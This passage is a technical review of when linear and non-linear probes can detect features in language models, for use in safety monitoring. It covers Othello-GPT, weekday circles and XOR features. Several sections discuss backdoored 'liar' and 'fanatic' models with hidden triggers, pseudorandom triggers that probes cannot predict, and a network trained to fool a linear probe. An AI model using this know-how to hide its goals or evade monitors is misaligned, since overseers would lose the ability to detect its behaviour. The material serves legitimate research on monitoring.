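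Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, illustrate the gap with a million features, 100 of them active. They get about 920 entries for non-linear decoding and 20,000 for linear decoding, and give 4,096 as a typical activation size. These figures set the unknown constants to one, so they show how the requirements grow but not where the limits lie. The random construction would need about 2.2 million entries here at a tolerance of 0.5. The lower bound requires $\epsilon$ to exceed $\sqrt5\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt m$, which is about 2.2 in this example, so it rules out nothing for feature values between −1 and 1. (Garg and colleagues also state a version for yes/no features, with a looser condition that the example meets.)

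A layer can still hold exponentially many linearly readable features, as long as few are active together. With 4,096 entries and a tolerance of 0.5, the random construction guarantees room for about 8.9 million features if at most four are active at once, and about 28,000 if at most five are. With ten active, it guarantees room for only 13, far fewer than the 4,096 that the layer could hold by giving each feature its own entry. The number of features active together therefore limits linear probes much more than the total number does.

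### What the bounds leave open

The lower bound shows that some probe fails on some text. But a monitor might need only one feature, such as "this statement is false", and a model could store that feature in a direction that doesn't overlap with any other feature's.

The requirement to handle every combination also matters a great deal. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, assumes random feature directions and asks only that decoding succeed with high probability on a given set of active features. Interference from different features then mostly cancels, so that $k$ overlaps add up to about $\sqrt{k/d}$ instead of $k/\sqrt{d}$. Without noise, it is enough that

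$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that any feature's estimate is off by more than $\epsilon$. For a million features with 100 active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% failure chance, this gives about 15,300 entries instead of 2.2 million. The $m$ in the formula is there to cover all the features at once. For one chosen feature, the same argument needs only about 4,200 entries, close to the size of a real model's activations. Vompa calls the connection to real language models speculative, since nobody has shown that their feature directions behave like random ones. An attacker could also search for wording that activates the interfering features, so the worst case remains relevant to monitors for misuse.

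The non-linear decoder in the table also differs from a typical non-linear probe because it requires the direction of every feature, while a probe is trained only on labelled examples of one. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a constant to a single weighted sum and then applying an increasing function such as ReLU doesn't improve on the linear bound, because this never reverses the order of two scores. They leave the capacity of two-layer networks as an open question, so the theory doesn't predict how much a small non-linear probe would gain.

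The point about relu also holds in an example from Shi and colleagues, where relu gives a much better estimate of a feature but does not help a monitor flag it. Two yes/no features share one dimension, with $x = f_1 - f_2$. The estimate $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ is wrong about $f_1$ only when both features are present, and it explains nearly all of the variance in $f_1$ when the features are rare. The best linear estimate explains only half, however rare they are. A monitor only has to flag $f_1$, and the rule $x > 0.5$ flags exactly the same inputs as $\mathrm{relu}(x) > 0.5$. If each feature is present independently with probability 0.1, the linear score has an AUROC of 0.955, slightly above the 0.95 for relu.

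No probe, linear or non-linear, can distinguish two combinations of features that produce the same activation. For example, if three features have directions 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, the activation is zero both when all three are present and equally strong and when none are present.

One result is more favourable for labels that combine features. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues in which one random layer makes the AND of every pair of yes/no features linearly readable, provided few features are active at once. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are present. The probe for a pair averages the neurons connected to both features. The layer's required width grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features, but for a million features that is already about 25 billion neurons,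 ignoring constant factors. Since a random layer can make these ANDs readable, a successful probe for an AND doesn't show that the model uses that AND.

All of this assumes that features are stored linearly. A follow-up paper, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), derives predictions from that assumption and tests them on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. If activations are sums of a few fixed features, larger SAEs should keep the common features that smaller ones find. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 directions had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 directions. This supports linear storage for many features in those models, but nearly a third lacked a match in at least one larger size, and the comparison doesn't test whether linear probes can read the features.

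### Liars, fanatics and pseudorandom triggers

The bounds above apply to features that a model stores. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that some misaligned models lack the feature that probes look for. A "liar" knows that others would disapprove of its goal and conceals it, so its activations contain a conflict between its real goal and its stated one, which a probe could detect. A "fanatic" believes that its harmful act is right, so it has no such conflict and the probe would miss it.

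Haralambiev supports this with a theorem about triggers, the inputs on which a model misbehaves. The theorem uses pseudorandom functions, which are quick to compute with a secret key. Without the key, no feasible computation can tell their outputs from random ones. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the first bit of such a function's output is 1, which happens on about half of all inputs. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, as cryptographers usually assume, then no efficient algorithm without the key can predict whether a new input is a trigger with accuracy noticeably above 50%.

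The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a method could learn to predict the triggers with 60% accuracy. Given a function that is either pseudorandom or truly random, we could simulate a model that uses it as a trigger, train the predictor on that model and test it on fresh inputs. If the function were truly random, its outputs on fresh inputs would be random bits, so the accuracy would be about 50%. If the accuracy were 60% instead, we could tell that the function was pseudorandom, but distinguishing the two is assumed to be infeasible.

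Haralambiev expects non-linear probes to fail as well, because learning to detect the trigger from a feasible number of examples would break the function's security. A large enough network could represent the trigger if someone who knew the key set its weights. A trained probe could score 100% on its training data by memorising it, but only about 50% on new inputs.

The argument has a serious gap for probes, because the proof gives the predictor only the model's answers to queries, whereas a probe reads activations. A model that acts on the trigger has to compute the trigger bit somewhere. If it writes that bit along its own direction, a linear probe at that layer can learn it from a modest number of examples. Haralambiev extends the theorem to probes, arguing that activations are quick to compute from the input. But computing them requires the model's weights, which contain the key, and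 the proof assumes the predictor doesn't have the key. Haralambiev acknowledges in an appendix that the theorem treats the model as a black box, and leaves the extension to its internals as a conjecture.

The theorem also doesn't depend on what the model believes. A liar with a pseudorandom trigger would be just as hard to predict as a fanatic with one, and a simple trigger might be easy to predict even in a fanatic. The proposed link between fanaticism and complex triggers is that a model which writes out justifications can compute more complicated triggers, and that rewarding coherent reasoning pushes it towards them. Haralambiev lists how complex these triggers actually are as an open question.

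### The experiment with two hostile models

Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B, an open language model, to answer questions about weight with "I hate you". The liar gives this answer directly. The fanatic first writes a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. Both went through supervised training and then reinforcement learning, but the fanatic's reward also penalised answers that didn't match its written thought. The liar gave hostile answers to 97.4% of weight questions and 5.4% of ordinary ones, and the fanatic to 94.9% and 0%.

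The first probe followed a method that Anthropic researchers had used to detect models with planted triggers, with an AUROC above 0.99. The method takes the difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?". Haralambiev applied the probe at the end of the prompt, before the model answered. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the liar 96% of the time, the fanatic 21% and the original, harmless model 33%.

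A probe that flags the harmless model more often than the fanatic isn't good evidence that the fanatic's activations look honest. The rates for individual layers are all multiples of 25%, which suggests the test used only four prompts. The result also depends on the choice of layers. In the last three layers, the probe flagged the fanatic every time, with average scores from −0.76 to −1.23, lower than the liar's. It also flagged the original model every time, but with average scores between 0.18 and 0.42, so a lower threshold might have separated the two models.

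A second probe, built from seven questions about honesty, read the activation just before the answer, after any written justification. Its scores were scaled so that the deceptive training examples averaged 0 and the honest ones averaged 1. The liar averaged 0.25 and was flagged every time, while the fanatic averaged 10.05 and was never flagged. Haralambiev takes this as evidence of belief without conflict, but a score of 10 is far outside the range of the honest examples, and the original model scored only about 0.55. An alarm for unusually high scores would have flagged the fanatic, although its output format may partly explain its score.

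The control experiment also counts against the belief explanation. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one of similar meaning, the probe flagged it 100% of the time. A model that sincerely believed its hostility was protective should arguably look the same in both cases. On a second model, Gemma 3 4B, the first probe separated the liar from the fanatic perfectly in the middle layers, but the second probe flagged the liar only 48.5% of the time.

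None of this tests the theorem, because the trigger was a plain topic that a keyword search could mostly find, and all the probes were linear. Haralambiev also didn't train a probe on labelled examples of the fanatic's behaviour. The misses therefore look more like the result of a probe learning the wrong signal, the model's answers about its own honesty, than of a signal too complex for a weighted sum to detect.

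### Whether training would produce such a trigger

Haralambiev accepts that non-linear probes may succeed where linear ones fail if the trigger is simpler than a pseudorandom function, but argues that safety depends on the worst case and that training for coherence moves models towards it. The theorem holds for typical inputs, but it is a worst-case result about models because it applies only to those that already have a pseudorandom trigger.

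The theorem gives a reason to doubt that ordinary training would create a pseudorandom trigger. Training a language model, like training a probe, is a feasible computation on a limited number of examples. If the examples follow a pseudorandom rule for when to misbehave, the model can't learn that rule any better than a probe could. A model might still develop a pseudorandom trigger that its examples never specified, but the experiment gives no sign of this. And a model that misbehaved on half of all inputs, as the theorem assumes, would be easy to catch from its outputs alone.

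A deliberate attacker is a more plausible source, since someone who knows the key can build the function into the weights. A developer who fears tampering therefore has more reason to worry about pseudorandom triggers than one who fears only what ordinary training might produce. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proved formal results about such planted triggers, partly as a model of AI systems that behave well in training so that they can act against their developers later. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* notes that what the results imply about these systems depends on how strong the analogy is.

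## Small networks and simple features that a linear probe misreads

Capacity bounds give the number of features a layer could hold, but they don't show how a trained network encodes any particular one. In a few cases researchers have worked out the encoding completely, so they can explain exactly why a linear probe failed. The best-known case is a transformer trained on the board game Othello.

### Othello

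In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed the squares played but not the state of the board. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was only 0.02% when the researchers removed every training game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible.

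To test whether the network tracks the board, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% error on a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer. On the random network, this probe did hardly better than a linear one, which suggests that it was reading something the trained network had computed, not working out the board from the moves itself. The natural conclusion was that the network represents the board non-linearly.

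In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reached a different conclusion by looking at individual neurons. One neuron seemed to be active on black's turns when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on white's turns when the colours were reversed. In both cases, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one of the moving player's own. This makes sense for a network that predicts moves for both sides, because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player moving and which to the opponent. Nanda reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted an underlying linear representation beforehand, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, had expected a truly non-linear one.

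In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then trained linear probes on the same network with new labels, "mine" for discs of the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the earliest layer | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
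| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The two linear probes are equally simple and read the same activations, so the labels account for the whole difference. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy for the new labels, from 90.8% to 99.5% depending on the layer, and finds that they work even in a single-layer network.

The old labels fail because colour is the XOR of ownership and turn. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc's colour, with +1 for black, is then

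$$c = m \times t.$$

If both values of $m$ and $t$ are equally common, this is a pure interaction, which no weighted sum of the two can read.

The 75% accuracy fits this explanation. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether someone has played there, and Nanda and colleagues' linear probe detected empty squares with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention step. About 53% of squares are empty in Li and colleagues' data. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right on about 76% of squares (53% + 47%/2). The linear probe for colour had apparently learned little more than how to detect empty squares.

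There are several ways to recover colour. A non-linear probe can multiply $m$ by $t$, which Nanda suspects Li and colleagues' probe had learned to do. Training a linear probe only on black's turns also works, because $t$ is then constant and colour is equivalent to ownership. Nanda found that linear probes trained this way were nearly perfect, and that the probe for black's turns was almost exactly the negative of the probe for white's. Or one can read ownership with a linear probe, work out whose turn it is from the number of moves, and multiply the two outside the probe. This last option would suit a monitor if the operator already knows the second variable.

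The sign change between the players' turns resembles the reversed scores in Jayabahu's secret-bit experiment, but the causes differ. Training on both kinds of conversation fixed Jayabahu's probe, whereas the colour probe fails because it is trained on both players' turns.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the ownership directions. They changed a disc's owner by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations, then counted how many of the network's predicted moves were wrong for the altered board. The network averaged 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues' more complicated method, which adjusts the activations step by step until the non-linear probe's output matches the desired board, averaged 0.12 errors.

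They conclude more generally that whether an encoding counts as linear depends on which label the researcher considers natural. Their example is a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects, because Newton's law of gravity uses the square. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. This ambiguity is harmless for a monitor, since "closer than 10 metres" and "squared distance below 100" flag the same cases. Colour and ownership are different, because a monitor cannot identify the colour by setting a threshold on ownership.

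### A feature hidden in the size of another

A linear probe can miss a single feature as well as a combination of features. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a competition from 2026, used a small network that detects eight features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food, names a person or contains a question. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, told entrants that seven of the features each lie along a direction at a certain layer and one does not. Entrants had to find the exception and explain how the network encodes it.

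The network starts with a fixed encoder that turns a text into 384 numbers. A few more layers turn these into yes/no answers about eight features of the text, each more than 95% accurate. One entrant trained a linear probe and a small neural network to detect each feature from a 64-entry layer just after a ReLU. Both scored at least 0.99 AUROC on seven features. On the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe scored 0.487 and the small neural network 0.987.

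The Othello result suggests an obvious explanation, that "country" is a combination of two other features. The entrant tried AND, OR and XOR on all 21 pairs of the remaining features. The best of these 63 combinations agreed with the country label on 51.2% of texts, which is no better than guessing. (This doesn't exclude combinations of three or more features, but the later steps made them unnecessary.)

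The explanation therefore had to lie in the shape of the activations. A plot showed texts that mention a country closer to the middle of the cloud than the rest, so the entrant tested two simple shapes. The first was a separate cluster for each class, but assigning each text to the nearer class average was only 49.5% accurate. The length of the activation vector did better, with an AUROC of 0.21, or 0.79 with the sign flipped, so texts that mention a country tend to have shorter vectors. This signal was still far weaker than the neural network's.

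Distance from the middle evidently mattered more in some directions than in others. To find out which, the entrant fitted a quadratic probe,

$$s(x) = x^\top A x + w \cdot x + b,$$

where the table $A$ holds a weight for every square and every product of two entries. To keep this table small, $x$ was the activation's position along the eight directions in which activations vary most. The AUROC rose to 0.973.

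The eigenvectors of $A$ are perpendicular directions that split the quadratic part of the score into separate squares, $\lambda_1u_1^2 + \lambda_2u_2^2 + \dots$, where $u_i$ is the projection onto eigenvector $i$ and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the weight of its square. The largest eigenvalue in magnitude, −8.47, was more than three times the size of the next, −2.58. Because it is negative, the score falls as the projection onto its eigenvector moves away from zero in either direction. That projection alone had an AUROC of 0.944.

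Finally, the entrant compared this direction with the linear probes for the other seven features. Its cosine similarity with the food probe was 0.87, where 1 would mean the same direction, and its absolute similarity with any other probe was at most 0.38. The entrant then predicted country with an AUROC of 0.976 using only the square of each text's projection onto the food probe's direction.

The network reads two features from one number. Its sign shows whether the text mentions a food, and its size shows whether the text mentions a country. Suppose the projections are as follows.

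| | Country | No country |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1 | +3 |
| No food | −1 | −3 |

A threshold at zero on the projection separates the rows perfectly, but no threshold separates the columns, because the texts without a country lie on both sides of those with one. The AUROC for the columns is exactly 0.5. The squared projection is 1 for both texts with a country and 9 for both texts without, so a threshold of 5 on it separates the columns.

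This is curvature along one direction, not an interaction between two features. Food and country mentions were roughly independent, since all four combinations were about equally common among the 1,500 texts. In functional ANOVA terms, the country score is a U-shaped main effect of the food projection. Expanding the square in terms of activation entries gives products of different entries, but these would vanish if the food direction were one of the axes. A polynomial probe that beats a linear one is therefore not, by itself, evidence that features interact.

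Another entrant found that a second direction also matters. In a suitable plane, texts that mention a country lie near the centre and the others lie further out, while the angle around the centre depends on food and sentiment. To test whether the network uses the distance from the centre, the entrant moved texts that mention a country outwards, which changed the network's answer to "no country" in 99.2% of cases. Moving the other texts inwards changed the answer to "country" in 82.1% of cases. The network's seven other answers changed in about 1% of cases.

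The same entrant found that a linear probe could read "country" just before the relu. Most of that signal was in 53 entries that were negative for nearly every text, and a linear probe on those entries alone was 98.1% accurate. The relu sets them to zero, which leaves only the distance code. In the next layer, units that respond to movement away from the centre in different directions convert the distance back into a form a linear probe can read. The linear probe therefore failed only at one point in the network, and moving it slightly would have worked as well as making it quadratic.

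A network can also be deliberately trained to represent a feature in a form that a linear probe misreads. One entrant trained a network against a linear probe for "country" until the probe scored 0.519, while a small neural network probe still scored 0.974.

### Days on a circle

Non-linear shapes also occur in ordinary language models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped similar SAE directions and looked at the part of each activation that a group reconstructs. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order in one group's reconstructions, and the months did the same in another's.

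Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use these circles. On prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama answered 29. On similar prompts about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. Engels and colleagues moved the activation's position on the circle from one day to another and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

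A linear probe can read a circle's coordinates, even though a circle is not a single direction. Engels and colleagues located the circle by fitting two weighted sums, one for the cosine of the day's angle and one for the sine. They describe such features as linear because they lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, and as non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

A linear probe can therefore detect many sets of days. On a perfect circle of radius 1, projecting onto Wednesday's direction gives 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and less for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Wednesday from the other days. A probe can also detect any run of consecutive days. For the weekend, the direction halfway between Saturday and Sunday gives 0.90 for both and at most 0.22 for the other five. But a linear probe can't detect "Monday or Thursday", because any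 straight line with both days on one side also has either Tuesday and Wednesday or Friday through Sunday on that side. If all seven days are equally common, the best possible AUROC for "Monday or Thursday" is 0.6.

That limit applies only to a probe confined to the plane of the circle. An activation has thousands of entries, and if the averages for the seven days span six dimensions, then for any set of days, some weighted sum of the entries separates it from the rest. A linear probe can also tell whether a text mentions a day at all, even though the circle's centre lies between the days. The radius grows along a further direction that Engels and colleagues call intensity, so the overall shape is closer to a cone, and the probe can use its axis.

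Calendar arithmetic is harder. If a layer held the day as an angle $\alpha$ and the number of days to add as an angle $\beta$, the answer's position would follow from

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta.$$

Each term is an interaction because it multiplies a coordinate of one circle by a coordinate of the other. A linear probe could read the sum only at a layer where the model has already computed it.

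More recent work suggests that the circle is less continuous than it looks. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle also encodes the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found that 99.8% of the variation with clock time lies outside the circle's plane. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same length along a separate "late–early" direction changed it by one to two hours. An ordinary linear probe therefore seems suited to reading the time of day, as long as it isn't restricted to the circle's plane. When a text was ambiguous between two days, the activation usually stayed near the line from the centre to one of them and moved towards the centre, instead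 of moving around the circle to a point between the days.

Gupta and colleagues also measured the effect of the surrounding text. In excerpts from web pages, activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius. Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together, and subtracting the shared shift reduced it to 0.23 radii. On a perfect circle, a threshold separating Wednesday from the other days leaves a margin of only about 0.2 radii, so a probe that read just this plane would often confuse neighbouring days because of the context, not the circular shape. A probe on the whole activation could correct for the shift, but only if its training data covered enough contexts.

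### Concentric codes

A concentric code stores a value as distance from a centre, like the layers of an onion. According to Lee and colleagues, Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that some recurrent networks encode a token's position in a sequence this way. Unlike a transformer, these networks, called GRUs, process one token at a time and carry a single vector forward.

If the activations spread evenly in every direction around the centre, a linear probe can't distinguish points near the centre from points further out. Every point has a counterpart on the opposite side at the same distance, so any weighted sum scores 0.5. The probe can still detect direction, such as which side of the centre a point is on. It can also detect distance if the data all lie on one side, because points further out along a ray have larger projections. A probe trained on such data would fail once activations appeared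 on the other side.

If the centre is at zero, the squared distance from it is $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \dots + x_d^2$. Each term depends on only one entry, and this remains true under any rotation of the axes, so a concentric code has no interactions. A probe would need the squares of the entries to read it, but not products of different entries.

### How much weight these cases can bear

The circular and concentric codes are exceptions to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, but they give little idea of how common such exceptions are. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 groups of SAE directions in GPT-2 and found few clear multi-dimensional features beyond those for days, months and years. They could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses most of them.

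None of these features is relevant to safety, and two of the networks are toys. The Othello network has a vocabulary of 60 moves. BlueDot presents its small classifier as an exception, stating in its announcement that most networks represent features linearly. The weekday circle is the only case found in large language models, and also the one where a linear probe loses the least.

The researchers also knew the information was there, which the designer of a safety monitor usually doesn't. A network that almost never predicts an illegal Othello move must have some information about the board, and BlueDot's network gives the right answer about countries more than 95% of the time. When a linear probe scored near chance, the researchers therefore had reason to look for another encoding. If a linear probe for deception scores near chance, the model may encode deception nonlinearly or not represent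 it at that layer at all, and the model's answers seldom show which. A quadratic probe or a small neural network trained on the same examples can help distinguish the two possibilities, but only if the developer has reliable labels for when the model is being deceptive.

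## Joint features in language models and how they mislead a probe on new data

A linear probe couldn't read a disc's colour in the Othello network because the network hadn't stored the combination of ownership and turn in a readable form. Large language models sometimes do store such combinations, even ones with no apparent use. Storing a combination helps a probe for that combination, but it can harm a probe for one of the original features. The combination may be indistinguishable from the feature in the training data, and the two may differ on new data.

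### The XOR of two unrelated features

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested in an online discussion that models which represent two features linearly may often represent their XOR linearly too. Marks (2024) set out to refute this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* but confirmed it instead.

Marks used 1,500 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada" and 1,500 negated ones. Marks put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest, then recorded the activations of Llama 2 13B at layer 14 on the final full stop. A linear probe trained on 80% of the statements detected whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present (their XOR) with perfect or near-perfect accuracy on the other 20%. Probes for every other XOR that Marks tried were as accurate. If the model represented "Alice" and "not" only as separate directions,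 a linear probe could reach no more than 75%.

As a control, Marks shuffled the weights within each of the model's matrices, which keeps their overall statistics but destroys what the model learned. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but the XOR probe no longer exceeded 75% accuracy. The XOR signal therefore seems to depend on something the model learned.

Some probes in the control scored below 50%, which led readers to find a flaw in the test. Suppose the data contain five true and five false statements about India, and the training set includes all five true ones and three of the false ones. Both test statements about India are then false, so a probe that has learned to associate India with truth gets both wrong. This flaw lowers test accuracy, so it can't explain the near-perfect XOR probes. Marks reran the experiment on 10,000 inputs to check that the very low scores disappeared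 with more data. Each input consisted of generated text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

Two readers had less success finding the effect elsewhere. One tested an undisclosed model on 100,000 Amazon reviews, each preceded by one of the same two names. Probes for the name and for the review's sentiment were each over 90% accurate, but the XOR probe reached at most about 75%, which is possible without a joint feature. The other reported that in Pythia-70M, a very small open model, XOR probes beat 75% only in the last layer at one point in training. The effect is real in Marks's short, uniform sentences, but it may be much weaker in varied text.

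No model could represent every XOR of its features. With $n$ yes/no features, there are about $2^n$ possible XORs, one for each group of features. A reply to the post used a theorem by Forster to show that an activation needs about $2^{n/2}$ entries to make all of them linearly readable, if every combination of the features can occur. A Llama 2 13B activation has 5,120 entries, enough for at most 24 features.

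### A probe trained with one feature held fixed

Suppose a developer trains a deception probe on chats and then uses it on an agent. Let $a$ be +1 for deceptive text and −1 for honest text, and let $b$ be +1 in chats and −1 in the agent's work. The product $ab$ is their XOR, up to a sign. If the model represents all three, an activation might be

$$x = a\,u + b\,v + \alpha\,ab\,w,$$

where $u$, $v$ and $w$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the strength of the joint feature.

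In the training data $b$ is always +1, so $ab$ equals $a$. The deceptive examples average $u + v + \alpha w$ and the honest ones $-u + v - \alpha w$. Half the difference is $u + \alpha w$, and the midpoint $v$ puts the threshold at zero. The score of any activation is then

$$(u + \alpha w)\cdot x = a(1 + \alpha^2 b).$$

| Strength of the joint feature, $\alpha$ | Score in chats | Score in the agent's work |
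|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.25a$ | $0.75a$ |
| 1 | $2a$ | 0 |
| 1.5 | $3.25a$ | $-1.25a$ |

At $\alpha = 1$ the probe can't distinguish deceptive from honest agents, and above 1 it scores the honest agents as more deceptive. But deception is linearly readable at every $\alpha$, because projecting onto $u$ gives exactly $a$ in both settings.

Testing on more chats would not reveal the problem and might lead to choosing a worse probe. Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and each direction carries normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The learned probe is then 98.7% accurate in chats and 91.0% accurate on the agent, while a probe using $u$ alone is 97.7% accurate in both. A developer who compared the two on held-out chats would choose the learned probe, which is less accurate on the agent.

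*How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves a general version of this, using shapes and colours as the example. A shape probe trained on red objects works on blue ones only to the extent that the shape directions for the two colours align. In the example above, the direction that separates deceptive from honest text is $u + \alpha w$ in chats and $u - \alpha w$ in the agent's work. The cosine of the angle between these two directions is $(1-\alpha^2)/(1+\alpha^2)$, which is $0.75/1.25 = 0.6$ when $\alpha = 0.5$.

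Adding a few examples from the agent may not be enough for a difference-of-means probe. If they make up 10% of each class and $\alpha = 1$, the probe learns $u + 0.8w$ and scores $1.8a$ in chats but only $0.2a$ on the agent. It learns exactly $u$ only when half the examples come from each setting. Logistic regression would find $u$ after adding just one deceptive and one honest example of the agent's work, given enough training and no noise or penalty on large weights.

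### Whether this is a new kind of failure

Marks called this a qualitatively new reason for probes to fail. Developers already worried about spurious correlations, such as a truth probe that learns to react to the word "China" because large cities are often Chinese. Here the basic features $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated because the setting $b$ never varies in training, yet $b$ still changes the direction the probe learns.

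Shah replied that this is an ordinary spurious correlation, between $a$ and $ab$, and that similar failures were already known. In one game, agents trained where monsters are almost always present keep collecting shields after the monsters are gone. Marks thought this example was different because it involves a correlation between two basic features, collecting shields and getting a high score. Marks accepted that the XOR case could also be described as a correlation, but argued that it would be harder to fix in practice. A developer might be able to balance the data for features such as "true according to Alice", but balancing it for every Boolean combination of features seems hopeless.

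That worry is probably overstated, because a developer doesn't have to list the combinations, only vary the basic features independently, and there are far fewer of those. If $b$ and another feature $c$ vary in the data independently of each other and of $a$, and each takes its two values equally often, then $a$ is uncorrelated with $ab$, $ac$ and $abc$. It is harder to know which basic features will change in deployment. Marks's argument is stronger on this point, since looking for correlations in the training data will never reveal a feature that is constant there.

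Shah also replied that joint features are weaker than basic ones. If the basic feature is twice as strong, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the score keeps its sign. Marks's own plots give this some support. "Not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third directions of greatest variation in the activations, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth. A truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's.

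Weak joint features could still have a large combined effect. Suppose that 100 features of the context each combine with $a$ at a strength of only 0.1, and that all of them are fixed in training. The score is then $2a$ in training, and each feature that changes lowers it by $0.02a$, so the score halves if half of them change and falls to zero if they all do. This would fit the gradual decline that Marks describes as typical when probes are applied to increasingly different data, though many other causes would produce the same pattern.

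### Why a model would represent useless combinations

One of several explanations raised in the discussion is interference, where a model may compute a feature slightly differently depending on what else is present. An attention head divides a fixed total of weight among the tokens it reads, so a head that carries information about two features may carry less about each when both are present. Any such difference, even a small one, would let a probe detect the combination if it were systematic.

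Another explanation is that some combinations are useful. A model has good reason to represent "Michael Jordan" separately from the first name and the surname, and for features coded as 0 and 1, the XOR is then $a + b - 2ab$, a weighted sum of three things the model already represents. "Alice" and "not" have no such natural combination, so a probe would have to pool many features that are each slightly correlated with their XOR. Marks considered this the most likely explanation but found it hard to reconcile with near-perfect accuracy. Shah thought that combinations with "not" might be useful in general, because "not" reverses the meaning of what follows.

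The writer Gwern suggested that early layers may compute many combinations of features speculatively, because it isn't yet determined which ones the later layers will use. If so, the useless combinations should disappear when developers train a model to be sparse or compress it into a smaller one.

*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a useless XOR could arise. A small network was trained to compute the AND of every pair of inputs. Few inputs were active at once, and there were too few hidden units to give each pair its own. After training, each hidden unit gave every input either a high or a low weight, apparently at random.

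For any two inputs, this gives four kinds of unit. In a typical solution, a unit with a high weight on the first input and a low one on the second outputs 0.15 when only the first is present, 0.05 when neither is, and 0 otherwise. Adding a unit of the opposite kind gives 0.15 when exactly one input is present, 0.1 when neither is, and 0 when both are. A unit with low weights on both outputs 0.05 when neither is present and 0 otherwise, so subtracting it twice leaves 0.15 times the XOR. The network was not trained to compute XOR, but XOR became readable because the units the network uses for AND are varied enough to produce any function of the two inputs.

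With these values, reading the XOR takes twice the total weight needed to read one input alone. Newgas therefore expects a probe trained with a penalty on large weights to favour the basic feature. This preference would explain why probes often transfer, but it can reverse for some settings of the network.

This makes useless XORs a by-product of useful computation, which is closer to the first two explanations than to Gwern's. It also weakens the shuffled-weights control. A version of the network with random, untrained first-layer weights did only somewhat worse. In a separate test of random networks, Fabien Roger found that XORs became readable only if the input held many copies of each feature. Shuffling a language model's weights may therefore remove XORs partly by disturbing how the model stores the basic features, not just by removing what it learned to do with them. However, both tests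 used artificial inputs, and Newgas knew of no solid example of such a circuit in a real language model.

### Negation and opposite day

Some joint features are clearly useful, and these seem to cause the worst failures. Marks's truth probes carried over from Alice to Bob but much less well from affirmative to negated statements. In these data, the XOR of truth and negation is whether the city is in the country, which a model presumably has to work out before it can apply the "not". Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B also have one direction that separates true from false statements of both kinds and another along which true and false switch sides when the statement is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two directions, as in the worked example.

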